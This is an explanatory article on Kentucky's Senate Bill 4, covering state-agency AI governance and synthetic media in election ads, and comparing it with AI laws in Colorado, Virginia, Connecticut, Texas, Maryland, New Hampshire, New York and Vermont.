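# Kentucky's Senate Bill 4, sponsored by Amanda Mays Bledsoe, compared with other state AI laws

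## What Kentucky's law requires, and Bledsoe's case for starting with government

Kentucky Senate Bill 4 (SB 4) is a law on how state agencies use artificial intelligence (AI). A shorter part deals with altered audio and video of candidates in election messages. Amanda Mays Bledsoe, a Republican state senator from Lexington, sponsored the bill, and Governor Andy Beshear signed it on March 24, 2025. The legislature had attached an emergency clause, so the law took effect the same day.

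State AI laws fall roughly into two groups. Private-sector laws put duties on companies that build or use AI, such as a lender that scores applicants or a firm that sells hiring software. Public-sector laws govern how government buys and uses AI. Colorado, Texas and Connecticut have laws that bind companies. SB 4 is almost entirely a public-sector law, which Bledsoe intended because she wanted Congress to write the rules for private business.

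The bill grew out of the AI Task Force, a group of Kentucky legislators that Bledsoe co-chaired in 2024 with Representative Josh Bray. Its assignment was broader than the resulting bill. According to LEX 18, a Lexington television station, it was to outline legislation to protect consumers "in both the private and public sectors". According to DataGuidance's *Kentucky*, the Legislative Research Commission, the legislature's research arm, reported in October 2024 that the executive branch had no uniform AI policy. The Cabinet for Health and Family Services, which had built its own framework, was the exception. The task force then issued seven findings and eleven recommendations, which LINK nky (2024) published that November.

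Bledsoe introduced SB 4 on February 18, 2025, with Senator Brandon Storm as co-sponsor. According to the Kentucky General Assembly's official history, *Senate Bill 4* (2025), the Senate passed the bill 30 to 3 on February 28. The House passed a substitute version 86 to 10 on March 13, and the Senate accepted it 33 to 4 the same day.

### What agencies must do

The stricter rules in the enacted text, the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to protection of information and declaring an emergency* (2025), depend on two definitions. A consequential decision is one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a citizen or business gets a service, or on the service's cost or terms. A high-risk AI system is one that makes a consequential decision by itself or is a "substantial factor" in making one. The Act does not define "substantial factor", but it excludes systems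 that perform a narrow procedural task, polish work that a person has already finished, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The exclusion for preparatory work could be large, because it arguably covers software that summarizes an applicant's file for a caseworker, even though the summary may determine the caseworker's decision.

The Commonwealth Office of Technology (COT), the state's IT agency, carries out the law. It must create an AI Governance Committee, which writes standards for state agencies in line with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI systems. The committee also keeps a central registry of the state's high-risk systems and generative systems (those that produce text, images, audio or video), and designs an approval process that records each application, the intended use and the reasons for the decision. COT had set up the committee by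 June 2025, according to Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Bledsoe Leads Kentucky AI Task Force into Second Phase* (2025).

Suppose that a state agency wants software to score applications for a grant. The agency submits the system for review, and COT's executive director has to "consider and document" several matters:

- how the system will avoid unlawful discrimination;
- how it will benefit citizens and serve the agency's goals;
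- how much human oversight it needs;
- what risks it carries, including to privacy, security, health and safety, and how to reduce them;
- how the state will control the data.

The agency may feed the system only the data it needs, and it must set a period for keeping that data.

The software is probably a high-risk AI system, because the score would weigh heavily in who gets the money. The law comes closest to a ban in its rules for these systems. COT's operating standards must prohibit using a high-risk AI system to make a consequential decision unless a risk management policy and program are in place. The policy must name the people and procedures responsible, and it must identify, reduce and document any bias that could affect the decision. It must also follow ISO/IEC 42001 or another nationally or internationally recognized framework, with allowance for the size of the agency, the purpose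 of the system and the sensitivity of the data. How strict the prohibition is in practice depends on what COT writes into the standards.

The agency must also post a clear and conspicuous public disclaimer that it uses AI, with information on how any outside vendor's product works, such as a system card (a developer's published description of a model). When an AI system makes "external decisions" about citizens, the agency must explain how it uses AI in the process and how much humans check the result. Individuals must have readily available ways to appeal a consequential decision that involves AI. The Act sets no deadline for an appeal and does not require a human to hear it.

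The disclaimer duty applies much more widely than the rules on high-risk AI systems. It covers any agency use of AI to make a decision about a citizen or business, to inform a decision, to "create an output", or to produce information that the public can see. But in an interview for the University of Kentucky podcast *Behind the Blue* (2026), Bledsoe said the goal was to put guardrails on higher-risk tools, not to control every minor use. "AI is not spellcheck," she said. Read literally, though, the disclaimer clause would cover many tools almost as simple as spellcheck.

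Starting in December 2025, COT reports each year to the Legislative Research Commission and a joint legislative committee. The reports include the registry, the applications with the reasons for approving or rejecting them, and the outside vendors under review. The law does not expressly require COT to publish the registry.

### What the House version dropped

Bledsoe's first draft of the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to protection of information and declaring an emergency* (2025) was stricter. It banned "unexplainable" AI from any decision-making or approval process in state government. Agencies had to show that AI was the best solution after examining alternatives, and COT's executive director had to approve or reject every request. Humans had to validate all outcomes of generative and high-risk systems for bias and correctness. Disclaimers had to list a vendor's data sets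 and describe the biases in its program.

None of this survived unchanged. Human review now varies with "the use case and potential risk", and system cards or similar documents can replace the details about data and bias. The official history understates these changes by describing the House substitute as keeping the original provisions while adding definitions, trade-secret protection and technical changes.

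The editing also left inconsistencies. The annual report must still cover approvals and rejections "in compliance with subsection (5)(c)". That subsection gave the director power to approve or reject systems in the first draft, but in the enacted law it concerns the degree of human oversight. Whether anyone must sign off on each system therefore depends on the process the committee designs. The final text also keeps the phrase "external decisions" but drops the draft's definition of an "external" AI system.

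### Who is covered, and what happens after a breach

Private companies have no direct duties under the agency rules. The Act defines a deployer as a state department, agency or administrative body that puts a high-risk AI system into use, and a developer as one that builds or substantially modifies such a system. Elsewhere, the Act uses "developers" in the ordinary sense, to mean the vendors whose documentation an agency passes on to the public. The law will affect vendors only indirectly, when an agency asks them for documents or COT lists them in its report.

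Even then, the agency sections do not require anyone to disclose trade secrets, "confidential or proprietary information" about a system's design or use, or anything that would create a security risk. This protection for vendors is reasonable for source code, but it could also leave a person appealing a decision without the information needed to challenge it. The Act has no procedure for settling that conflict.

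Sections 1 to 3, which contain all the agency rules, set no penalty and give individuals no right to sue over a breach (a "private right of action"). If an agency never posts its disclaimer, the remedies are COT's review, the annual report and pressure from legislators, all within government. A resident might still have a claim under another law, such as a discrimination statute.

It is less clear whether the rules cover universities and the offices of elected officials, such as the attorney general. One paragraph of the statute that SB 4 amends, on COT's duty to run the state's technology infrastructure, exempts a list of bodies including agencies led by a statewide elected official, the nine public institutions of postsecondary education, the retirement systems and the state lottery. The new paragraph on AI policy covers "departments, agencies, and administrative bodies" and has no exemptions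 of its own, so on a plain reading the earlier ones do not apply to it.

However, the committee's policies may not cover a university with its own network, because they bind bodies that use "the Commonwealth's information technology and technology infrastructure". The disclaimer duty has no such condition, so the university could still owe the public a notice if it counts as a state agency. The Act does not settle whether it does.

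The bill's definition of an AI system is unfinished. It excludes a system used for development, prototyping and research "before such artificial intelligence system", and the sentence ends there. The parallel exclusion for general-purpose AI models ends with "is released on the market", which is presumably what the drafters intended here too. The codified version, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for KRS 42.720 to 42.742*, has the same gap. A court could fill it without much trouble. It would be harder to decide when an agency's pilot project stops being research, since a system that a state builds for its own use may never reach a market.

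### Altered media in election messages

The election sections do apply to private parties. They revive a 2024 Bledsoe proposal, *An Act relating to elections and declaring an emergency* (Kentucky General Assembly, 2024), which never got past a House committee. If a message uses "synthetic media" to alter a candidate's appearance, action or speech, the candidate can ask a circuit court to order a clear and conspicuous disclosure on it. The candidate sues the sponsor, defined as whoever pays for the message. The court may award attorney's fees to the winning side, and a sponsor who ignores the order faces penalties under campaign finance law.

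Broadcasters and other media are mostly safe from suit. They risk liability if they remove a disclosure and don't fix the problem after notice, or if they alter a message so that it becomes synthetic media. Since July 15, 2026, the amended statute, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Action against use of synthetic media in electioneering communication*, has limited liability for altering a message to cases where the medium acts "with intent to deceive or mislead".

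Senator Gex Williams, a Republican from Verona, supported much of the bill but voted against it in the Senate and filed an amendment to remove Sections 4 and 5. Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky Senate passes bill that would regulate the state government’s use* (2025) reported that he called them "patently infringement on the free rights of a number of individuals". He meant both political candidates and ordinary users of X. He also objected to the bill's exceptions, which include news coverage and editorials, and asked who would be left without the freedom to share a realistic but false image.

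The enacted text addresses much of Williams's objection. It does not ban any message, and a sponsor who includes a clear disclosure has a complete defense. The candidate must prove the use of synthetic media by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An ordinary X user who posts a fake video without paying to distribute it does not appear to count as a sponsor. Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Bledsoe’s Bill Establishing AI Framework for State Government and Promoting Innovation, Accountability* (2025) described two further changes that Secretary of State Michael Adams, who testified for the bill in the House, pointed to. One removed judges' power to order an ad taken down. The other removed still images from the definition, because disputes over whether someone had manipulated a picture could lead to lawsuits. Williams's remaining objection is that a compelled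 label still burdens political speech, and the Act has no general exemption for satire.

These concessions, together with the drafting, leave the sections rather weak. They cover only messages within 45 days of an election that refer to a ballot measure or to a candidate for "state, county, city, or district office", and they exclude independent expenditures. The definition of synthetic media requires "generative adversarial network techniques", which in computer science means one design in which two neural networks train against each other. Many current video generators work differently, though the Act's own definition of the term is loose enough that a court might include them. The definition of synthetic media also compares the fake with an "unaltered, original version", which a wholly invented scene does not have.

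The 2026 Republican primary between Congressman Thomas Massie and Ed Gallrein showed how this might work in practice. One political action committee (PAC) ran a fake video of Massie checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen, and another ran one of Gallrein fleeing a battlefield. WKMS's *AI ‘deepfake’ ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026) reported that the Massie ad carried a small notice calling it satirical and AI-made, while the Gallrein ad had no apparent disclosure. A spokesperson for the state attorney general told the station that the campaigns could file a civil complaint. But both ads came from PACs independent of the campaigns, so the exclusion for independent expenditures might have defeated either claim. It is also unclear whether a seat in Congress is a "district office". Massie complained that older voters would believe the video,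 and a label in the corner of the screen may do little to prevent that.

### Why government first

Bledsoe starts from what the state can decide for itself. She told the University of Kentucky's trustees in spring 2025, in remarks broadcast in KET's *Legislators Discuss Future of A.I. Task Force*, that the group had "decided to really stay only on the public sector" and had asked, "what is Kentucky going to do?" It chose to vary the rules with the risk. Agencies would use AI where it improved services or made government more efficient, and limit it where it meant "more than we want government to have".

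The research commission's finding strengthens this case, because Kentucky could not credibly tell companies how to use AI while most of its own executive branch had no common policy. People also have fewer alternatives to a government decision than to most commercial ones. Someone turned down by a bank's software can try another bank, but there is no second state agency to issue a license or pay a benefit. And a legislature can direct its own agencies without first building a system to police thousands of businesses.

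Bledsoe told the Senate that AI is a powerful tool but "should never become a crutch", Louisville Public Media reported. She said it should "enhance human efficiency and decision making, but it must not replace it." SB 4 partly follows this principle by requiring agencies to explain human involvement and offer an appeal. But it still allows a high-risk AI system to make a consequential decision by itself if the agency has a risk management program and the standards do not require human review for that use.

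After the first Senate vote, Bledsoe urged Congress to "be proactive in establishing a framework within the private sector" that would promote innovation but put the safety and privacy of Americans first, according to Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Senate Passes Bledsoe’s Bill Establishing an AI Framework for State Government* (2025). She repeated the appeal on final passage. The Kentucky Chamber of Commerce later gave legislators a business argument against a patchwork of state laws. While Kentucky waits for Congress to act, SB 4 does nothing for a Kentuckian whom an employer's or insurer's AI treats unfairly.

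Bledsoe has not treated the limit as permanent. In the 2026 podcast interview, she named consumer protection, privacy and the safety of minors online among the issues ahead. The Kentucky General Assembly's *AI Task Force Recommendations* urges legislators to consider protections for minors on social media and to work with professional boards on when their members should use AI.

Companies in Kentucky also face some rules on automated decisions. According to Ungovr's *Kentucky* (2026), the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act, a separate privacy law in force since January 1, 2026, requires covered companies to carry out impact assessments for automated profiling that has legal or similarly significant effects. Consumers can opt out of such profiling. The same summary describes the state's general consumer protection law as the other main tool against private firms, and cites the attorney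 general's January 2026 action against the chatbot company Character.AI as an example.

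## Laws that bind private companies: Colorado, Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

Employers, lenders, landlords and insurers make most of the decisions about who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or an insurance policy. SB 4 does not apply to any of them, and Congress has passed no general law on how they may use AI. This gap is the strongest argument state legislators have for binding companies. Discrimination law already covers many of these decisions, but it is hard for applicants to use if they don't know how the decision was made. Applicants who never learn that software scored them are unlikely to find out that the score was based on someone else's eviction record.

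The argument for starting with government depends on people being able to go elsewhere when a private company refuses them. That is harder when companies buy the same product. If most landlords in a city use one screening tool, its mistakes about an applicant recur from building to building.

### Colorado's first law

Colorado acted first. Democratic Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored Senate Bill 24-205, and Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite reservations about its effect on business. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), it was the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems.

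Companies had to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The term covered unlawful differential impact on a protected group as well as unlawful differential treatment, so a landlord could breach the duty without meaning to discriminate. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact at least once a year and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general. They also had to notify people before using a system to make a decision about them. After an adverse decision, they had to give the person the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the program and the assessments but still had to give the notices.

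None of these duties took effect. Businesses criticized the breadth of the risk management and impact assessment rules, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

### The xAI lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI, which develops Grok, sued Colorado Attorney General Philip Weiser in federal court. It relied on the First Amendment, due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden interstate trade. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the act's discrimination provisions would force developers to re-engineer their models' outputs to match the state's preferred viewpoints. The US Justice Department joined the case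 two weeks later. The department alleged that the law itself compelled and authorized discrimination by race, sex and other protected characteristics, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

The court has not ruled on these claims. On April 27 a magistrate judge granted the parties' joint request for a stay. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) requires xAI to ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to implement the law. Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs before the court decides that request or within 14 days after the decision. The order also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in the same legislative session.

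### Colorado's replacement

Rodriguez and Senator James Coleman introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the general duty of care, the risk management program and the impact assessments. It mostly requires companies to give people information and a way to challenge a decision. The law regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The main duties apply when the technology's output "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, residential property, lending, insurance, health care,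 or essential government services and public benefits.

Developers must tell deployers a tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limits. Deployers must notify people before using the tool, although a prominent public posting near the point of application is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language. The deployer must also give the person simple instructions for requesting the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

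The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request meaningful human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and cannot default to the system's output. But the deployer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could excuse many refusals. The right to correct data also excludes scores and predictions, so an applicant could have a false eviction record corrected and ask for reconsideration, but could not demand a different score.

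Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Individuals get no new right to sue, but they keep their claims under existing discrimination law. In such a lawsuit, the developer and deployer are each liable for their share of the fault, and a contract between them generally cannot shift one's liability for its own discrimination onto the other.

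Some industries face lighter requirements under Colorado's law. Insurers subject to the state's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Lenders can rely on notices they already send under federal credit law if those notices also meet Colorado's requirements. Health-care providers are exempt from most of the law's duties toward patients, though they must give a general notice and explain AI-based decisions on financial assistance. But the law has no exemption for small companies, and it also applies to nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*.

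Both Colorado laws cover decisions about essential government services, but it is unclear whether they bind the agencies that provide those services. SB 26-189 defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado" and does not specify whether that includes a benefits office. Armstrong and Vivek assume that state agencies will have to comply.

According to their note, legislative analysts had expected SB 24-205 to have little effect on agencies. Most state eligibility systems follow legal rules that people have programmed into them, and the analysts assumed the law did not cover such systems. Since then, vendors have added generative AI to many ordinary software products. The new definition of ADMT is also broader because it refers to "computation" and does not mention AI, so it could cover an old eligibility program that only applies fixed rules.

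### The dispute over Colorado's rules

How much protection the law gives depends largely on what "materially influence" means. To meet that standard under the statute, the tool's output must affect the outcome and be more than a de minimis (trivial) factor. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two ways to apply this test.

Suppose a landlord reads an applicant's pay stubs and references, sees a low score from a screening tool, and refuses the application. The score is de minimis under the first standard only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental, so it would probably count. It is de minimis under the second if it was not a "substantial factor", which may be true when other evidence played a significantly larger role. Both standards presume material influence if the landlord saw the score before deciding and the outcome matched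 it. The landlord could rebut that presumption under the first standard by showing a judgment recorded before the score arrived. Under the second, it may be enough that someone with the necessary authority and knowledge independently reviewed substantial other information pointing the same way.

The department's revised draft of October 6 adopted the second standard, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. This brings back much of the test in SB 24-205, which, like SB 4, used the phrase "substantial factor".

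Crenshaw still objects that the presumption catches a trained reviewer who agrees with the tool for independent reasons. This is a fair criticism of the trigger, but the landlord, unlike the applicant, knows how the decision was made, so it makes sense for the landlord to supply the evidence. The greater danger is probably that the presumption will be too easy to rebut. A landlord who keeps pay stubs on file could claim to have reviewed them independently and then owe the applicant no explanation. The privacy group EPIC testified at the October 26 hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

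The October draft also requires deployers to name their sources of personal data, down to specific data brokers and courts, a disputed requirement that matters particularly for rental screening. Crenshaw says that tracing every source may be impossible and that categories such as "public records" should be enough. The statute calls for the "types, categories, and sources" of data. Crenshaw argues that naming every source would make listing categories pointless, but accepting categories alone would make the word "sources" redundant. Under Crenshaw's fallback proposal, companies would name only whoever supplied the data directly, so an applicant would at least know where to start correcting a false record.

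The attorney general must adopt the rules by January 1, 2027, but appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. If the rules were adopted on the last day, xAI would have until January 29 to file its motion. Companies will therefore have legal duties from January 1 that the attorney general cannot yet enforce. Enforcement may start slowly even after the stay ends. Crenshaw quotes the department's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and complains that this promise is not binding.

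The new law also removes the duty of care that xAI and the Justice Department challenged in the lawsuit. It excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their usage policies forbid such use. xAI may therefore find it harder to show that the new law harms it, although it could still object to compelled disclosures.

### Virginia's veto

Virginia nearly became the second state with a law like Colorado's first one. House Bill 2094, sponsored by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, would have required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination from July 1, 2026. Deployers would have needed a risk management program and impact assessments. They would also have had to disclose their use of a high-risk AI system, explain adverse decisions, and let people correct their data and appeal.

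The bill defined covered systems more narrowly than SB 24-205. It covered a system only if its developer or deployer specifically intended it to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in one, and a substantial factor had to be the "principal basis" for the decision. The law might not have applied to a landlord who weighed a system's score equally with income and references. The attorney general could have sought up to $1,000 for an ordinary violation and up to $10,000 for a willful one.

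Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025, the day Beshear signed SB 4 in Kentucky. Youngkin argued that a rigid framework would not keep up with a fast-moving industry, would reduce jobs and investment in Virginia, and would most burden startups and small firms without large compliance departments. He also pointed to existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data use. The concern about small firms is a good argument against requiring annual paperwork for every system, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to tell applicants why they were rejected. Existing discrimination law is of limited use to people who do not know that software was involved.

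### Connecticut's narrower law

In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, wrote Senate Bill 2, which would have put duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. The Senate passed it in April 2024, but its main opponent, Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto, and the House never voted. Lamont worried that a small state would drive away a young industry by regulating it before other states did. Maroney introduced a softer version in 2025, which the Senate passed 32 to 4. Lamont's administration still opposed it, and it also died without a House vote.

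Connecticut enacted a narrower measure, SB 5 (Public Act 26-15), in 2026. One of the duties that began on October 1 requires employers to disclose whether AI was involved in mass layoffs, in the notices they must send beforehand under the federal WARN Act (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). These disclosures could show how often companies replace workers with AI, though that depends largely on how candidly employers answer. The requirement doesn't help applicants whom a hiring tool screens out, because they were never employees.

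### Texas and the test of intent

Texas began with a bill much like Colorado's. In December 2024, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed House Bill 1709, which would have required reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk AI systems. After objections from business and conservative groups, Capriglione filed a much narrower version, House Bill 149, in March 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June as the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

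For private companies, TRAIGA mostly bans certain intentional misuses of AI. Nobody may develop or deploy a system with the intent to incite self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. The law also bans systems built solely to violate constitutional rights or to produce child sexual abuse material. It states that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. If a tenant-screening tool rejected Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants, the attorney general would still need other evidence that the landlord or vendor intended to discriminate, which is hard to find when a model has learned a pattern nobody intended.

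TRAIGA places additional duties on government agencies. An agency must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and it may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior or personal characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified harm. The law also restricts how agencies identify people from biometric data. A separate Texas law, SB 1964, imposes more extensive requirements on agencies.

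Only the attorney general can enforce TRAIGA, and must first allow 60 days to cure a violation. After that, a curable violation costs $10,000 to $12,000, and one that cannot be cured costs $80,000 to $200,000. A continuing violation can bring a further penalty of up to $40,000 a day. The penalties for violations that cannot be cured are much higher than Colorado's maximum or those in the Virginia bill, but TRAIGA applies to far less private conduct.

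### The same error under each law

The table shows what two hypothetical applicants would be owed after AI tools give them low scores. Both applicants' files contain the same error, an eviction that belongs to someone with a similar name. A private landlord refuses one applicant an apartment, and a state agency refuses the other housing assistance. The table assumes that the score mattered enough to meet each law's test.

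| Law | Rental applicant, private landlord | Benefits applicant, state agency |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky SB 4 | Nothing | A public disclaimer, an account of how the agency used AI and how much humans checked it, and an appeal |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (replaced before it took effect) | Advance notice, the main reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if feasible | The same, if the agency counts as a deployer |
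| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 1, 2027) | Advance notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable | The same, if the agency counts as a deployer |
| Virginia HB 2094 (vetoed) | Notice, reasons, correction of data and an appeal | Nothing, because its list of decisions left out public benefits |
| Connecticut's 2026 law | Apparently nothing; its layoff disclosure does not apply | Apparently nothing; a separate 2023 law governs agencies |
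| Texas TRAIGA | No explanation or appeal; a ban on intentional discrimination | Notice only if the applicant interacts with the AI system; bans on social scoring |

The benefits applicant would have some advantages in Kentucky over Colorado. SB 4 prohibits an agency from using the tool for such a decision without a risk management program, which Colorado's new law no longer requires of anyone. An agency that tested its tool properly might catch the mistaken eviction before anyone lost assistance. After a refusal, however, Colorado offers more. It sets a deadline for the explanation and gives the applicant a way to find the wrong record, and any human reviewer must look at the evidence behind the score. SB 4 guarantees the applicant an appeal, but it doesn't guarantee a human reviewer or require the agency to say where the eviction record came from.

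## Laws on government use of AI in other states

At least five states had laws on government use of AI before Kentucky passed SB 4 in March 2025. Connecticut's and Maryland's are the most similar to SB 4, which also requires a central office to set standards and agencies to examine a system's risks. New Hampshire's differs most because it bans particular uses of AI. New York twice enacted stricter rules than Kentucky's but repealed them within about two months each time.

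### Vermont and Connecticut

Vermont acted first, with Act 132 in May 2022. According to the Vermont Agency of Digital Services, the act created an inventory (what SB 4 calls a registry) of the automated decision systems that state government was developing, using or buying. It also set up a Division of Artificial Intelligence to review those systems and propose a code of ethics.

Connecticut went further in June 2023 with SB 1103, which became Public Act 23-16. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), the Department of Administrative Services must publish an annual online list of every AI system in use at state agencies. Each entry names the vendor, describes what the system does, and records whether it makes or informs decisions and whether anyone assessed its impact beforehand. The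 state withholds details that would compromise a system's security, according to the State of Connecticut's *AI Inventory*.

SB 4's registry is narrower than Connecticut's and may never become public. Unless it does, Kentuckians have to rely on the agency's disclaimer to learn whether the benefits office uses a scoring tool, which Connecticut residents can check themselves.

Since February 2024, Connecticut agencies have also had to assess any AI system before using it, to ensure that it will not cause unlawful discrimination or an unlawful disparate impact, even an unintended one. An agency may not use a system if the agency's head determines that it would cause either. The Department of Administrative Services keeps checking systems once they are in use, and the state's courts follow similar rules.

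Connecticut's ban is stricter than SB 4, which requires a risk management program only for high-risk AI systems and does not mention disparate impact. But the ban depends on the judgment of an agency head who may already want to use the system.

The act also does little for the benefits applicant whose file contains someone else's eviction. It requires no notice, explanation or appeal, so the applicant would have to use whatever appeal the benefits program already offers. The assessment might not catch the mistake either, because it is designed to find discrimination, and mismatched names can affect people in any group. Kentucky's review, by contrast, must consider data quality. Connecticut's 2026 law, SB 5, amended the 2023 act, according to the law firm Orrick.

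### Maryland

Maryland's SB 818 resembles SB 4 most in structure. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024) requires the Department of Information Technology to write policies for high-risk AI in consultation with a subcabinet of senior officials. The Maryland General Assembly records a final Senate vote of 45 to 0, and Governor Wes Moore approved the bill in May 2024.

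The act is much clearer about whom it covers than SB 4, which leaves unclear whether it covers universities and elected officials. The act applies to the executive branch but exempts the attorney general, the comptroller and the treasurer, who must adopt compatible policies of their own. It also covers public universities, except when they use AI solely for research or academic purposes. Even then, they must have compatible policies and report their high-risk systems each year.

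Maryland's definition of high-risk AI is also broader. It includes AI that is significantly likely to affect people's rights or their access to critical resources, as well as AI that could significantly affect human life, well-being or critical infrastructure. AI that controls a state-run water plant could qualify in Maryland but probably not in Kentucky, where a high-risk system has to play a part in a decision about someone's services.

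Maryland agencies had to list their high-risk systems by December 1, 2025, and the department must publish a combined statewide list. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-803* (2025) gives agencies until December 31, 2026 to complete impact assessments of systems bought since February 1 of that year, and until July 2027 to assess older ones. An agency could use a scoring tool bought in March 2026 for nine months before assessing it. Systems bought in 2027 or later fall under a separate duty to conduct "regular" assessments on a schedule the subcabinet sets.

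The department's policies provide some protection in the meantime. Since July 2025, agencies have been barred from buying or deploying any new AI system that doesn't comply with them.

Under Maryland's law, people learn about a system mainly after it has harmed them. If someone alerts the department to possible harm, the department must notify those it determines were negatively affected and advise them on "available options to opt out", according to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-804* (2025). The act does not require any such option to exist. SB 4 is better for benefits applicants on this point because it requires a disclaimer from the start and an appeal.

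### New Hampshire's bans

New Hampshire's HB 1688 has no impact assessments and no risk management programs. Instead, the enacted text, LegiScan's *Relative to the use of artificial intelligence by state agencies* (2024), prohibits three uses of AI:

- classifying people by behavior, socioeconomic status or personal characteristics in a way that results in unlawful discrimination;
- identifying people in public spaces by face or other biometric data, in real time and at a distance, unless law enforcement has a warrant;
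- making deepfakes for a deceptive or malicious purpose.

The law covers all three branches of state government but exempts research systems at state-funded colleges. Agencies had nine months to review their systems and remove any that the law prohibits. The Department of Information Technology must report each year on what they found and post the report on its website. Kentucky has no comparable list of banned uses. Under SB 4, an agency could run facial recognition in a public square if COT's standards allowed it and no other law prohibited it.

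If an AI recommendation or decision cannot be reversed, New Hampshire also requires a person to review it before it takes effect. The reviewer must hold an appropriate position and know the system's limitations. This rule is stricter than SB 4, which lets human review vary with the risk, but it is hard to tell which decisions it covers. An agency could argue that it can always reverse a refusal of housing assistance, even though an applicant who loses an apartment in the meantime may not get it back. The law's examples of irreversible decisions include "interpreting and applying the laws of the state", which might cover the refusal anyway.

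The sponsor, Representative Thomas Cormen, a Democrat and former Dartmouth computer science professor, had also proposed banning behavioral manipulation and classifications with a disparate impact (Rayno, 2024, *Prohibitions on Artificial Intelligence Use by State Agencies Explored*). Neither ban is in the enacted list, although the ban on manipulation still appears in the official summary at the top of the text.

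Denis Goulet, the state's information technology commissioner, agreed with most of what Cormen wanted but opposed putting it in a statute so early. Vendors were adding AI to many of the platforms the state used, and Goulet wanted to be able to correct a flaw without waiting for the legislature. Goulet also objected that the bill did nothing to protect the state's data.

SB 4 would meet both objections, since it leaves most of the standards to COT and limits the data that agencies can put into AI systems. But COT can also loosen a standard without a vote. Goulet's argument is persuasive for technical requirements, which go out of date quickly, but less so for Cormen's bans, because a rule against malicious deepfakes does not need revising with every software update.

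### New York's repeals

New York's law, as first enacted, would have helped a benefits applicant more than the other laws in this section. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act) in December 2024. The original wording, in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 402*, barred agencies from using an automated system without "continued and operational meaningful human review" to deliver public assistance or perform other functions with a material impact on someone's rights, safety or welfare. Agencies also had to send impact assessments to the governor and the legislature.

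Large technology companies lobbied against the law, arguing that it could slow the state's testing and use of new technology, according to Silicon UK's *New York Agencies Must Publish AI Assessments Under New Law*. On February 14, 2025, Hochul signed amendments that removed the human review and the assessments, as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reported. New York legislators often pass such "chapter amendments" early in a session to revise a bill the governor has just signed.

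The amended law requires the state to keep an inventory of AI systems that affect the public's safety, welfare or rights. Agencies must publish lists of the software they use to automate decisions such as hiring, pay and firing. The law also kept its protections for public employees, which SB 4 lacks. Agencies may not use AI in ways that cause employees to lose their jobs or that transfer their existing duties to a machine.

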